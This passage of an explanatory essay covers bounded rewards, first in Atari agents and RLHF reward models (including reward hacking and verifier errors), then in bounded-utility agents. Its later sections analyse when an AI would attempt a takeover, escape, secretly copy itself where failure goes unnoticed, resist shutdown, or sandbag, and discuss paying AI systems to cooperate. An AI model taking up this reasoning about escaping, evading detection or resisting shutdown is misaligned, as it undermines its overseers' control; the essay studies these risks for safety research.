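Clipping can therefore raise an agent's score even though it gives the agent the wrong objective. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues found this with a different type of agent, whose median score over the Atari games was clearly higher with clipping than with Pop-Art. They suggest that scoring often is a good goal in many Atari games and may also be easier to learn.

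They also tested whether the settings developed for Atari work elsewhere. On 28 simulated control tasks, an agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive components did much better than one with the usual Atari settings, including clipping. The rewards in these tasks were already between 0 and 1, so clipping left them unchanged and could not have distorted the goal. The advantage must have come from Pop-Art's rescaling or the other components.

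### The transformed Bellman operator

Pohlen and colleagues also left the rewards unclipped, but compressed the values that the network learns. Their compression function is

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01·z

where sign(z) is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. The network stores a value of 99 as 9.99 and a value of 9,999 as 199, so a hundredfold difference becomes a twentyfold one. The small linear term limits how much errors grow when the agent reverses the compression.

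To update an estimate, the agent decompresses the stored value q of the best next action, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result:

target = h(r + γ·h⁻¹(q))

This update is called the transformed Bellman operator. If nothing in the environment is random, repeated updates bring an action's stored value to h(Q), where Q is its true value. Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest true value also has the highest stored value. In the example at the start of this section, the stored value is 2.42 for ten rewards of 1 and 10.05 for a single reward of 100, so the agent correctly chooses the single reward.

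This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the agent averages values after compressing them. The three options from the beginning then have the following stored values.

| Option | True average | Average after compression |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 for certain | 10 | 2.42 |
| B: half chance of 30 | 15 | 2.43 |
| C: 1% chance of 10,000 | 100 | 1.99 |

The agent chooses B, although C has the highest average. Pohlen and colleagues designed h to stabilise learning, but in random environments it also makes the agent risk-averse about gains. It doesn't bound the agent's utility, since h grows without limit.

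The agent decompresses future values before adding the next reward, so it evaluates a gamble the same way whatever it has already collected. If it has 20 units and faces the three options as its last choice, it still chooses B. An agent that maximised the expected value of h applied to its total would instead choose C, with an expected utility of 5.74, against 5.21 for B and 4.87 for A.

In random environments, the updates are also less certain to settle on a single set of values. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the updates do settle if γ is below a limit that depends on h. For their function the limit is about 0.02, but they used γ = 0.999, so the proof doesn't cover their agent, although its training was stable in practice.

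The full agent also learned from human demonstrations and used an extra term in its training objective to keep its estimates consistent over time. With a larger network, it beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. In tests on six games, replacing the transformed operator with the ordinary one made performance significantly worse.

Pohlen and colleagues also replaced the transformed operator with Pop-Art, which led to significantly worse results overall. They suggest that the demonstrations may have been a problem for Pop-Art because they exposed the agent to large rewards from the start of training. The network may have made harmful updates before the running mean and standard deviation had adjusted. The comparison doesn't show that compression is better than Pop-Art for agents that learn without demonstrations.

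### Later agents

Compression nevertheless became the more common choice. In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) called it the dominant method for learning from unclipped Atari rewards. Several large agents used it, including Agent57, which Dann and Thangarajah considered the state of the art.

Both methods have trouble when rewards grow a lot within a single task. Dann and Thangarajah built a game that starts as Pong and, once the player has scored ten points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent made little progress beyond Pong, probably because the large rewards increased the standard deviation so much that the Pong rewards became too small to learn from. An agent with compressed values got somewhat further. In a version of Pong where each point the player scored doubled all later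 rewards, both agents essentially failed.

Their alternative, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into several parts that all lie between −1 and 1. The parts have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent fills them in order. A reward of 6.5, for example, becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because

1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5

The network learns a separate value for each part, and the agent uses their weighted sum to choose an action. Each part of the reward is bounded, but the weighted sum of the parts equals the original reward. With 21 parts, this works for rewards up to about two million. Spectral DQN got much further than the other two agents in both modified games. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both agents in three and lost to one of them in one.

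Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found another weakness of Pop-Art in *Return-based Scaling*. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets when it reaches a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. This made Pop-Art's running statistics jump, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Schaul and colleagues instead divide the network's errors by a scale calculated from all the rewards and returns the agent has seen, so a single outlier has less influence.

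Schaul and colleagues also found a way to benefit from clipped rewards without making them the agent's final goal. Their agent learned ten sets of values at once, five from clipped rewards and five from the original ones, each with a different discount factor. Before each game, it chose which set to follow based on the unclipped scores each had achieved so far. The agent could therefore pursue frequent small rewards in games where this led to a higher score, and large rewards elsewhere. This worked much better when they rescaled the errors of each set separately, because otherwise the sets with the largest errors dominated the shared network's training.

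## Bounded rewards in the training of language models

An Atari agent's rewards come from the game's score. Developers of language models often have no such score for the quality of an answer, so they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its output as the reward. Bounding this reward can stabilise learning, as it did in Atari, and can also limit the damage from the second model's errors.

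### How a reward model scores answers

People, or another model, first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model then learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. A score difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely to win, a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance, and a difference of 4.6 gives it 99%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the scores are unbounded. As with other rewards learned from comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary, and here it can be set separately for each prompt.

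Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The penalty is a positive number β times the KL divergence

KL = Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where P(y) is the new probability of answer y and Q(y) is its probability under the starting model.

The score is only a proxy reward, and training can raise it while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Fu and colleagues give two examples. One model, when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, wrote an incoherent string of technical and space-related words. Another, when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing prices.

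### Putting a ceiling on the score

Fu and colleagues started from Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in a dataset called UltraFeedback. They also trained a reward model, which agreed with about 70% of the comparisons in a test set. They then used its scores to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in one pass over about 33,000 examples. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the new answers were better than the starting model's.

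When the scores were left unchanged, the proxy reward kept rising while the new model won fewer and fewer comparisons. Fu and colleagues then replaced each score r with min(r, c), where c is a fixed ceiling. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward but improved the win rate. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, so training can also be restrained without a bound.

They also compared several ways to transform the scores. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the reference answers come from the starting model. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a second test, scored out of 10.

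| Reward for a score r | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| r, unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| r, clipped to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| r, rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| ln σ(r − a high reference score) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| σ(r − reference score) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping and standardisation did no better than the unchanged scores, and led to answers more than three times as long as the starting model's. The centred sigmoid in the last row did best. Its win rate stayed high when Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, while the win rate of min–max rescaling fell.

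### Why clipping failed

The clipped reward is bounded at any moment, but its limits move with the scores. Suppose the first scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the limits are −2 and 2. An answer that scores 6 gets a reward of 2. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, which raises the mean. Once the mean is 5, with the same standard deviation, the limits are 3 and 7, and the same answer gets a reward of 6. The model can therefore keep increasing its reward by writing answers that score higher and higher. This fits the result of the ceiling test, where the limit was fixed and quality improved.

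Min–max rescaling also has moving limits, so something else must explain why it worked better. One possibility is that it divides by the whole range of scores so far, which is usually several times the standard deviation. Even a large increase in the score then adds little to the reward, while the KL penalty stays the same size and so counts for more.

Fixed limits don't always make much difference. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to reason about long documents with a reward that could not exceed 1 but had no lower limit. Clipping the reward at −1 raised the model's overall test score only from 36.23 to 36.98.

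### The reward as a chance of winning

The centred sigmoid is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a new answer and a reference answer, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. Fu and colleagues averaged this probability over ten reference answers per prompt, but found that one was enough.

Maximising this probability can favour different behaviour from maximising the score. Suppose one model's answers always score 2 points above the reference, while another's score 10 points above it half the time and 4 points below it otherwise. The second model has a higher average advantage (3 points against 2) but a lower average chance of winning (51% against 88%).

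The predicted probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, but became less reliable beyond that. The sigmoid still increases with the score in this range, but an answer can gain at most another 0.2 in reward.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed the logarithm of the same probability, ln σ(r − r_ref). Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Suppose β = 1, and one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference while a second has a 99.9% chance. With the raw scores, the second answer's factor is about 10 times the first's, although people would hardly notice the difference between the answers. With the logarithm, it is only 1.01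 times as large.

They also wanted to combine several goals. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, taken separately, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The raw scores of the two answers have the same total. Adding the logarithms of these chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgements are independent for a given answer, these products are the chances of beating the reference on both goals.

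In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, this reward led to higher win rates than the raw scores, whatever the KL divergence from the starting model. It also reduced shortcuts such as telling users to consult a professional. However, ln σ is bounded only above, so an answer 10 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10. This may be one reason the reward did worse in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but the two methods also used different reference scores.

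### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the model close to answers that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while its answers are no better than that model's.

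For example, suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Answers scoring above t then contribute at least 10 to the average score, whatever t is, but the new policy's KL divergence from the starting model shrinks as t grows.

| t | Old probability of a score above t | New probability | KL divergence |
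|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 |

A bounded reward prevents this. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of K can change the average reward by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.00015 can therefore raise the average by no more than 0.009.

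Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average score, instead of each answer's reward, doesn't help. Once the average is near the bound, raising it further gains almost nothing, so the model does best by relying on rarer and more extreme errors, which reduces the KL penalty.

Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a designer clips the profits of a stock-trading agent, which then has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. It proves that a fixed divergence then keeps the average reward bounded, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

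Heavy tails are probably not the main cause of the reward hacking that researchers have seen so far. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences of words and symbols with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

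They prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily good answers. Since training with real reward models can make answers worse, they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. If the answers the reward model overrates most are also bad, training will favour them even without heavy tails.

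### Wrong rankings

A bound limits how much an overrated answer can gain, but a strictly increasing map leaves a wrong ranking unchanged. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a good answer scoring 1 point above the reference and a meaningless one scoring 8 points above it. The last column shows the probability of the meaningless answer divided by that of the good one, under the best policy for β = 0.1.

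| Reward | Good answer | Meaningless answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points above the reference | 1 | 8 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Centred sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.9997 | 15 |
| Points clamped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sigmoid greatly reduces the ratio, but training still favors the meaningless answer. With β = 0.01, the sigmoid's ratio rises to more than 400 billion, so a bound offers little protection if the KL penalty is weak and training continues for long enough.

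The clamp removes the incentive to write the meaningless answer, but it also removes any incentive to improve on the good one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, saw this drawback when they used rewards to steer a fixed model as it wrote. With one method, answers scored an average of 3.10 with unchanged rewards, 2.96 with a plain cap, and 3.37 with a sigmoid centred on a threshold for each prompt.

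If the scores are correct, the best bounded reward provably gives the maximum reward B to every answer that scores above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average score of the resulting policy. The bound also limits how far the model can drift, since no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(B/β). But if the scores are wrong, this reward can give the maximum to a bad answer.

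Real reward models make such mistakes. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

Another experiment used reward models trained on comparisons that mostly favored following instructions but sometimes favored hedging words such as "possibly". When 10% of the comparisons were about hedging, clipping the most extreme rewards worked well. At 20%, the clipped rewards led the language model to sacrifice correctness. Clipping the extremes leaves the preference for hedging intact within the remaining range.

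Viswanathan and colleagues' method groups answers whose reward-model scores aren't reliably different and gives each group a single reward. This limited the hedging and preserved correctness. In 24 comparisons with the raw scores of four existing reward models, the method was clearly better in 10 and not significantly worse in any.

### Training without a critic

Fu and colleagues repeated their test with four base models on a different set of dialogues, comparing the centred sigmoid with unchanged scores. With PPO, the unchanged scores led to reward hacking in three models, and two of these collapsed, while the sigmoid kept training stable. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with either reward. To check the model that judged the answers, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers themselves. One preferred the trained model's answer in 70% of pairs and the other in 71.5%,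 close to the judge's 68.5%.

PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts future rewards so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better than expected. Fu and colleagues think bounding the reward helps partly because very large rewards make these predictions harder to learn. They also tested two other algorithms, one with a critic (A2C) and one without (GRPO).

With A2C, Gemma2-2B ended training with a win rate of about 74% with the sigmoid and 40% with unchanged scores. The differences were smaller with GRPO. Llama3.1-8B ended at about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it, while Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly lower with the sigmoid, at 81% compared with 84% without it. The sigmoid did little to improve the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell.

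GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 or adding 5 to each therefore changes nothing. With two answers per prompt, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, only the sign of the difference matters, so no strictly increasing map has any effect.

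With larger groups, the shape of the map still matters. Suppose five answers score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the reference scores 1.

| Score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | −1.55 |
| 1 | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.46 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.23 |

No advantage in a group of five can exceed 2, so GRPO already limits the effect of a single extreme score. However, an extreme score also makes the advantages of the other four answers nearly equal, while the sigmoid preserves the differences between them. This may help explain why the sigmoid made a smaller difference with GRPO but sometimes still helped.

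### Pass/fail rewards

For mathematics and programming tasks, a program can often check an answer and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. These rewards are bounded from the start, but standardising them can still change what the model learns.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise GRPO for giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If four of eight answers pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages of a pass and a fail differ by 2. If seven pass, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the difference is 3.

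According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, the probability of passing. An improvement from 0% to 10% then counts about three times as much as one from 50% to 60%.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. It also drops the division by answer length, which had reduced the per-word penalty for long wrong answers. In a small test with a one-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The improvement was no larger than the variation between runs.

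Neither version learns anything from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. If each answer has a 95% chance of passing, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. *GRRM* (2026) describes the same problem with AI judges that often give translations the maximum score. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) restored the learning signal by adding wrong answers to such groups.

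A pass/fail reward can also be wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, but the checker rejects three quarters of these because of their format. Another 20% are wrong but pass because of a gap in the tests. At first, 30% of answers pass. If training makes the accepted answers more likely in equal proportion until all answers pass, only a third will be correct, down from 40% before training.

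*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls in this way. Its remedy uses audits, which reveal whether a sample of answers is really correct and so provide information that no transformation of the reward could.

Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter in practice. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some think that training is robust to them and that any hacking comes from the base model, while others find that training amplifies hacking. The direction of the errors also matters. In experiments with four-billion-parameter models, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that damage increased 2.3 times as steeply with a checker's errors when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict.

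For answers that a program can't check, developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The training had mainly improved completeness and other criteria that check whether something is present in the answer, and the rubrics had left out important ways an answer could fail.

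## How an agent behaves when its utility is near the bound

An agent with a bounded utility function has little left to gain near its upper bound, but it still prefers a slightly higher expected utility to a slightly lower one. It therefore won't necessarily stop once it has enough, though people often expect it to. Whether and how it tries to close the remaining gap depends on the plans available to it and on what it could lose by trying them.

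### Making sure of the stamps

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a stamp-collecting agent to explain the problem. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has at least 100 stamps at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. It orders 100 stamps, which have a 99% chance of arriving. Extra stamps add no utility, but the agent can still raise its chance of having at least 100 by ordering 100 more from other sellers. If each order fails independently, the chances of having at least 100 stamps are as follows.

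| Orders | Chance of at least 100 stamps | Utility gained from the last order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000099 |
| 4 | 99.999999% | 0.00000099 |

Each gain is a hundredth of the one before but never zero, so an agent that can order stamps for free never stops ordering. Once the stamps arrive, it can count them, recount them in case it made a mistake, install better cameras in case the old ones are faulty, and hire guards.

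*Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Even after it appears to have made them, it can put more resources to use, because it is never completely certain that there are ten. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers to turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it even slightly more likely that at least one car is pink.

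An agent with linear utility would waste less on checking, because it can't use the resources it spends on guards to get more stamps. The bounded agent has no other use for its surplus. If it has 10,000 stamps, it can sell 9,900 of them to pay for guards without losing any utility.

The agent stops placing orders if its utility function includes a penalty for effort. If every order lowers its utility by 0.001, it places the second order but not the third. As with a clamp, the designer has to subtract this penalty after applying the bound. The penalty must also cover the side effects that people care about, because an agent penalized only for using its own electricity has no reason to avoid plans that use other people's.

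Rounding can also stop the agent. If it stores its chance of success as a 64-bit number, the value rounds to exactly 1 after nine orders.

Another remedy is to cap the expected utility instead of the utility. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure of having ten paperclips, it has no reason to make more or to keep counting. Arbital describes a similar AI that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95.

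Such a rule lets the agent stop but doesn't require it to, since turning all matter into pink cars also meets the target. An agent that can rewrite itself may become a maximiser, because a maximiser will usually meet the target too. The rule also violates the independence condition. With a target of 9, the agent is indifferent between options with expected utilities of 10 and 12. If each option instead comes with a half chance of getting utility 0, the expected utilities fall to 5 and 6, and the agent prefers the option with 6. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, represents these preferences.

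### When a drastic plan is worth the risk

So far, extra effort could only help the agent. Now suppose it is 99% sure of its 100 stamps and considers taking over the world to protect them. If the plan works, the stamps are completely safe, but if it fails, people shut the agent down and it ends up with none. The plan's expected utility equals its chance of success, so the agent should try it only if that chance is above 99%.

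If a linear agent in the same position could make 10²⁰ stamps by taking over, it would accept about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of success. The bounded agent gains nothing from those extra stamps. Checking also makes the bounded agent more cautious about drastic plans, because once a recount has made it 99.9999% sure, a takeover has to be more reliable than that.

Not every failure would cost the agent everything. Let q be its current chance of having 100 stamps, s the plan's chance of success, and f the chance of still having 100 stamps if the plan fails. The plan is worth trying if

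s + (1 − s)·f > q, which means s > (q − f)/(1 − f)

For an agent that is 99% sure, this gives the following thresholds.

| Chance of having 100 stamps after a failure | The plan must succeed more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% of the time |
| 90% | 90% of the time |
| 98% | 50% of the time |
| 99% | 0% of the time |

The agent therefore avoids plans that could make it lose its stamps, but it will try almost any plan whose failure would not harm it. For example, it may secretly try to copy itself to another computer if nobody would notice or respond to a failed attempt. People can discourage such plans by making it likely that they will detect a failure and shut the agent down.

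The effect of greater ability is hard to predict. A more capable agent is more likely to find a takeover plan that almost never fails, but it is also better at securing its stamps by safe means, which raises the threshold a takeover plan must meet.

The agent's behavior also depends on how long it has to keep its stamps. If there is a 0.01% chance each year that someone destroys them, an agent that needs them for one year has a 99.99% chance of keeping them. An agent that needs them for 1,000 years has only a 90.5% chance, so it would accept a 95% chance of removing the threat for good.

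### At the lower bound

An agent at its lower bound cannot lose any more utility. Suppose the stamp collector learns that its owner will switch it off tonight and sell the collection. Its expected utility is 0, so any plan with a positive chance of success is an improvement, however much damage a failure would do to everyone else. In the formula above, q, f and the threshold for s are all 0.

A lower bound can also make an agent ignore the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose an agent's utility is minus the number of people hurt, but never less than −100. Once 100 people are hurt, it doesn't care whether the number rises to 100,000. It also takes reckless gambles before it reaches the limit. If 90 people will be hurt unless it acts, it will accept a plan with a 20% chance of saving everyone and an 80% chance of hurting a million. The plan hurts 800,000 people on average, but the agent values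 it at 0.8 × (−100) = −80 and doing nothing at −90.

With a smooth lower limit, the agent would still prefer 100 injuries to 100,000. But the difference in utility may be so small that even a slight chance of avoiding all injuries outweighs it.

### Giving an AI system something to lose

An AI system with goals its developers didn't intend may be in the stamp collector's position. If it expects them to change its goals or shut it down, it loses little by rebelling. In 2011, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon suggested offering such a system a reward for cooperating, and making sure it cares much more about getting something than about getting everything.

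Salamon's *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* describes a system with an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If the system's utility is bounded and the reward for cooperating would bring that utility very close to the bound, the system prefers to cooperate as long as it considers the reward sufficiently more likely than a successful escape.

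A bound at an enormous value would not by itself make an agent risk-averse. Salamon's example is a system whose goal is to have copies of a particular genome, up to a limit of n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough for n copies, the system prefers a sure trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If n copies would fill the universe, the 10% chance is worth 100 billion times as much as the sure trillionth. If n is far larger still, the system's choice may depend mainly on a tiny chance, such as 10⁻²⁰, that unknown physics would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. Salamon thought such a system might still be fairly risk-averse, because controlling the whole universe would not make its physics experiments proportionally more successful.

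She also warned that the system may doubt that people will keep their promise, and that a very powerful system may be more confident of escaping than of getting the reward. She considered the approach an extra safety measure and advised against relying on it.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill developed a similar proposal in June 2026, in the Forethought report that recommends the exponential utility function. Suppose a system's utility is

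u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which would give it W dollars, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the system cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised, and a 49% chance that it will get nothing.

However large W is, its utility is below 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is below 0.5. Cooperating is therefore better for every W if

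0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) ≥ 0.5

e^(−0.01x) ≤ 0.01/0.51 = 1/51

x ≥ 100·ln 51 ≈ 393.18

An offer of $394 is enough. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer must be at least 100·ln(p/(p − q)) dollars.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $71 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
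| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 50% | 50% | no fixed amount is enough |

A linear system with a 51% chance of payment would want about 98% of what it could gain by taking over.

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, which is about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future money by 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, partly because developers might misjudge how risk-averse the system is.

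Payment could also stop a system from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose it could complete a safety task that would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A system with linear utility would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while one with this exponential utility function would do it for $1.99. Developers could also pay a system to reveal its real goals, for example by letting it spend money as it likes and watching what it buys.

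### Objections and replies

No payment will deter a system from rebelling if it is more confident of taking over than of being paid. If a system is certain of a salary with a present value of $800, its utility is 0.9997, so it rebels only if its chance of success is above 99.97%. A sufficiently powerful system might be that confident. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with weaker systems first. A weaker system has to consider that an apparent opportunity to escape may be a test or may be monitored. If it accepted a deal, it could help people align more powerful systems.

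Critics worry that risk aversion would only delay rebellions until they are likely to succeed. A risk-neutral system might try earlier and fail, which would give people clear evidence of the danger. But getting evidence this way relies on takeover attempts that might succeed. Developers can also get evidence through deals. For instance, a developer could give a system $100 with instructions to donate it to a particular charity, promise not to punish it for disobeying, and see whether it spends the money on something else.

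Another objection is that people often want AI systems to take risks, for example in research or business. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the system would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge funds similarly employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and design bonuses that lead those traders to take more risks with the fund's money. The system also would not necessarily work less as it gets richer, because its utility function describes how it chooses between gambles and does not determine how hard it will work for another dollar.

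Paying for good work is harder when nobody can judge it yet, as often happens in alignment research. Developers could check a sample of the work in depth, or promise to pay a bonus later. If the system would have to wait five years and discounts money by 10% a year, the $394 would have to rise to about $633. The system must also believe that people will still be able and willing to pay then.

#### Losses without a lower limit

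The utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) has an upper bound but no lower bound. The lack of a lower bound makes no difference if the system cares only about its wealth and can't go into debt. But a system may use its wealth for a goal that can go arbitrarily badly. In an example from Thornley and MacAskill, a system wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones.

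With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, this system's utility is 1 − e²⁰, or about −485 million. Even a one in 100 million chance of this outcome lowers its expected utility by 4.85, while no number of blue paperclips can raise its utility above 1. It would therefore rather have no paperclips than accept this risk in return for almost certainly getting a huge number of blue ones.

Such a system might rebel to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and a successful rebellion would prevent this. With the same chance of success as before, rebelling reduces the risk to 10%, while cooperating leaves it at 20%. But if the system cooperates and gets paid, it can spend the $394 on 394 blue paperclips. If the catastrophe happens, these reduce the loss of utility by a factor of about 51.

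| Choice | Catastrophe without payment | Catastrophe with payment | Equivalent risk without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% | 9.8% + 10.2%/51 ≈ 10% |

At $393.18, the two risks are equal, and at $394 cooperating is slightly better. The system cares almost as much about making a catastrophe a little less bad as about preventing it. This reply fails if the payment would be useless in a catastrophe, for example because the system could no longer spend it.

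The same concern could make a system disobey instructions. If it expects to have a 50% chance of receiving and using its payment in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that increase the risk of catastrophe up to about twofold. With a 90% chance, it will tolerate a tenfold increase, and with a 99.9% chance, a thousandfold increase. If the original risk is tiny, even ordinary instructions might increase it by a larger factor. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints. They think it fits better with a goal of following instructions, because disobedience is then the catastrophe.

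Outsiders could try to exploit the system's preferences with bribes or threats. A bribe has to be credible. If the system thinks an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it values even an offer of the whole universe less than a 51% chance of $394 from its developers. Threats are a bigger problem, because a threatened loss can be large enough to outweigh any payment even if the threat is unlikely to be genuine.

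Whether an agent has reason to give in to a threat depends on how much doing so would reduce the risk. The agent's developers can usually observe it more closely than an outsider can, and they could promise to compensate it for reporting threats. An agent that expects this may do better by reporting a threat than by giving in. A lower bound on utility would directly limit how much a threat could put at risk, but an agent at that bound would again be reckless because it would have nothing left to lose.

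#### Uncertainty and repeated gambles

Taking over might also appeal to a risk-averse system because it would make the future more predictable. If the system cooperates, people's decisions may change how many paperclips there are in the long run. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that if a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, this uncertainty, however large, raises the payment needed for cooperation by less than the price of a quarter of a paperclip. The uncertainty also affects failed rebellions, so it isn't only a drawback of cooperating.

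A system with exponential utility has no reason to become less cautious when it faces many independent gambles, though it might reason that the risks average out. With no wealth, it rejects a gamble that pays X dollars if the average of e^(−0.01X) is above 1. For two independent gambles taken together, this average is the product of the two separate averages, so it is above 1 if both of them are. The system therefore also rejects a thousand such gambles taken together.

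### Whether training can instil the preference

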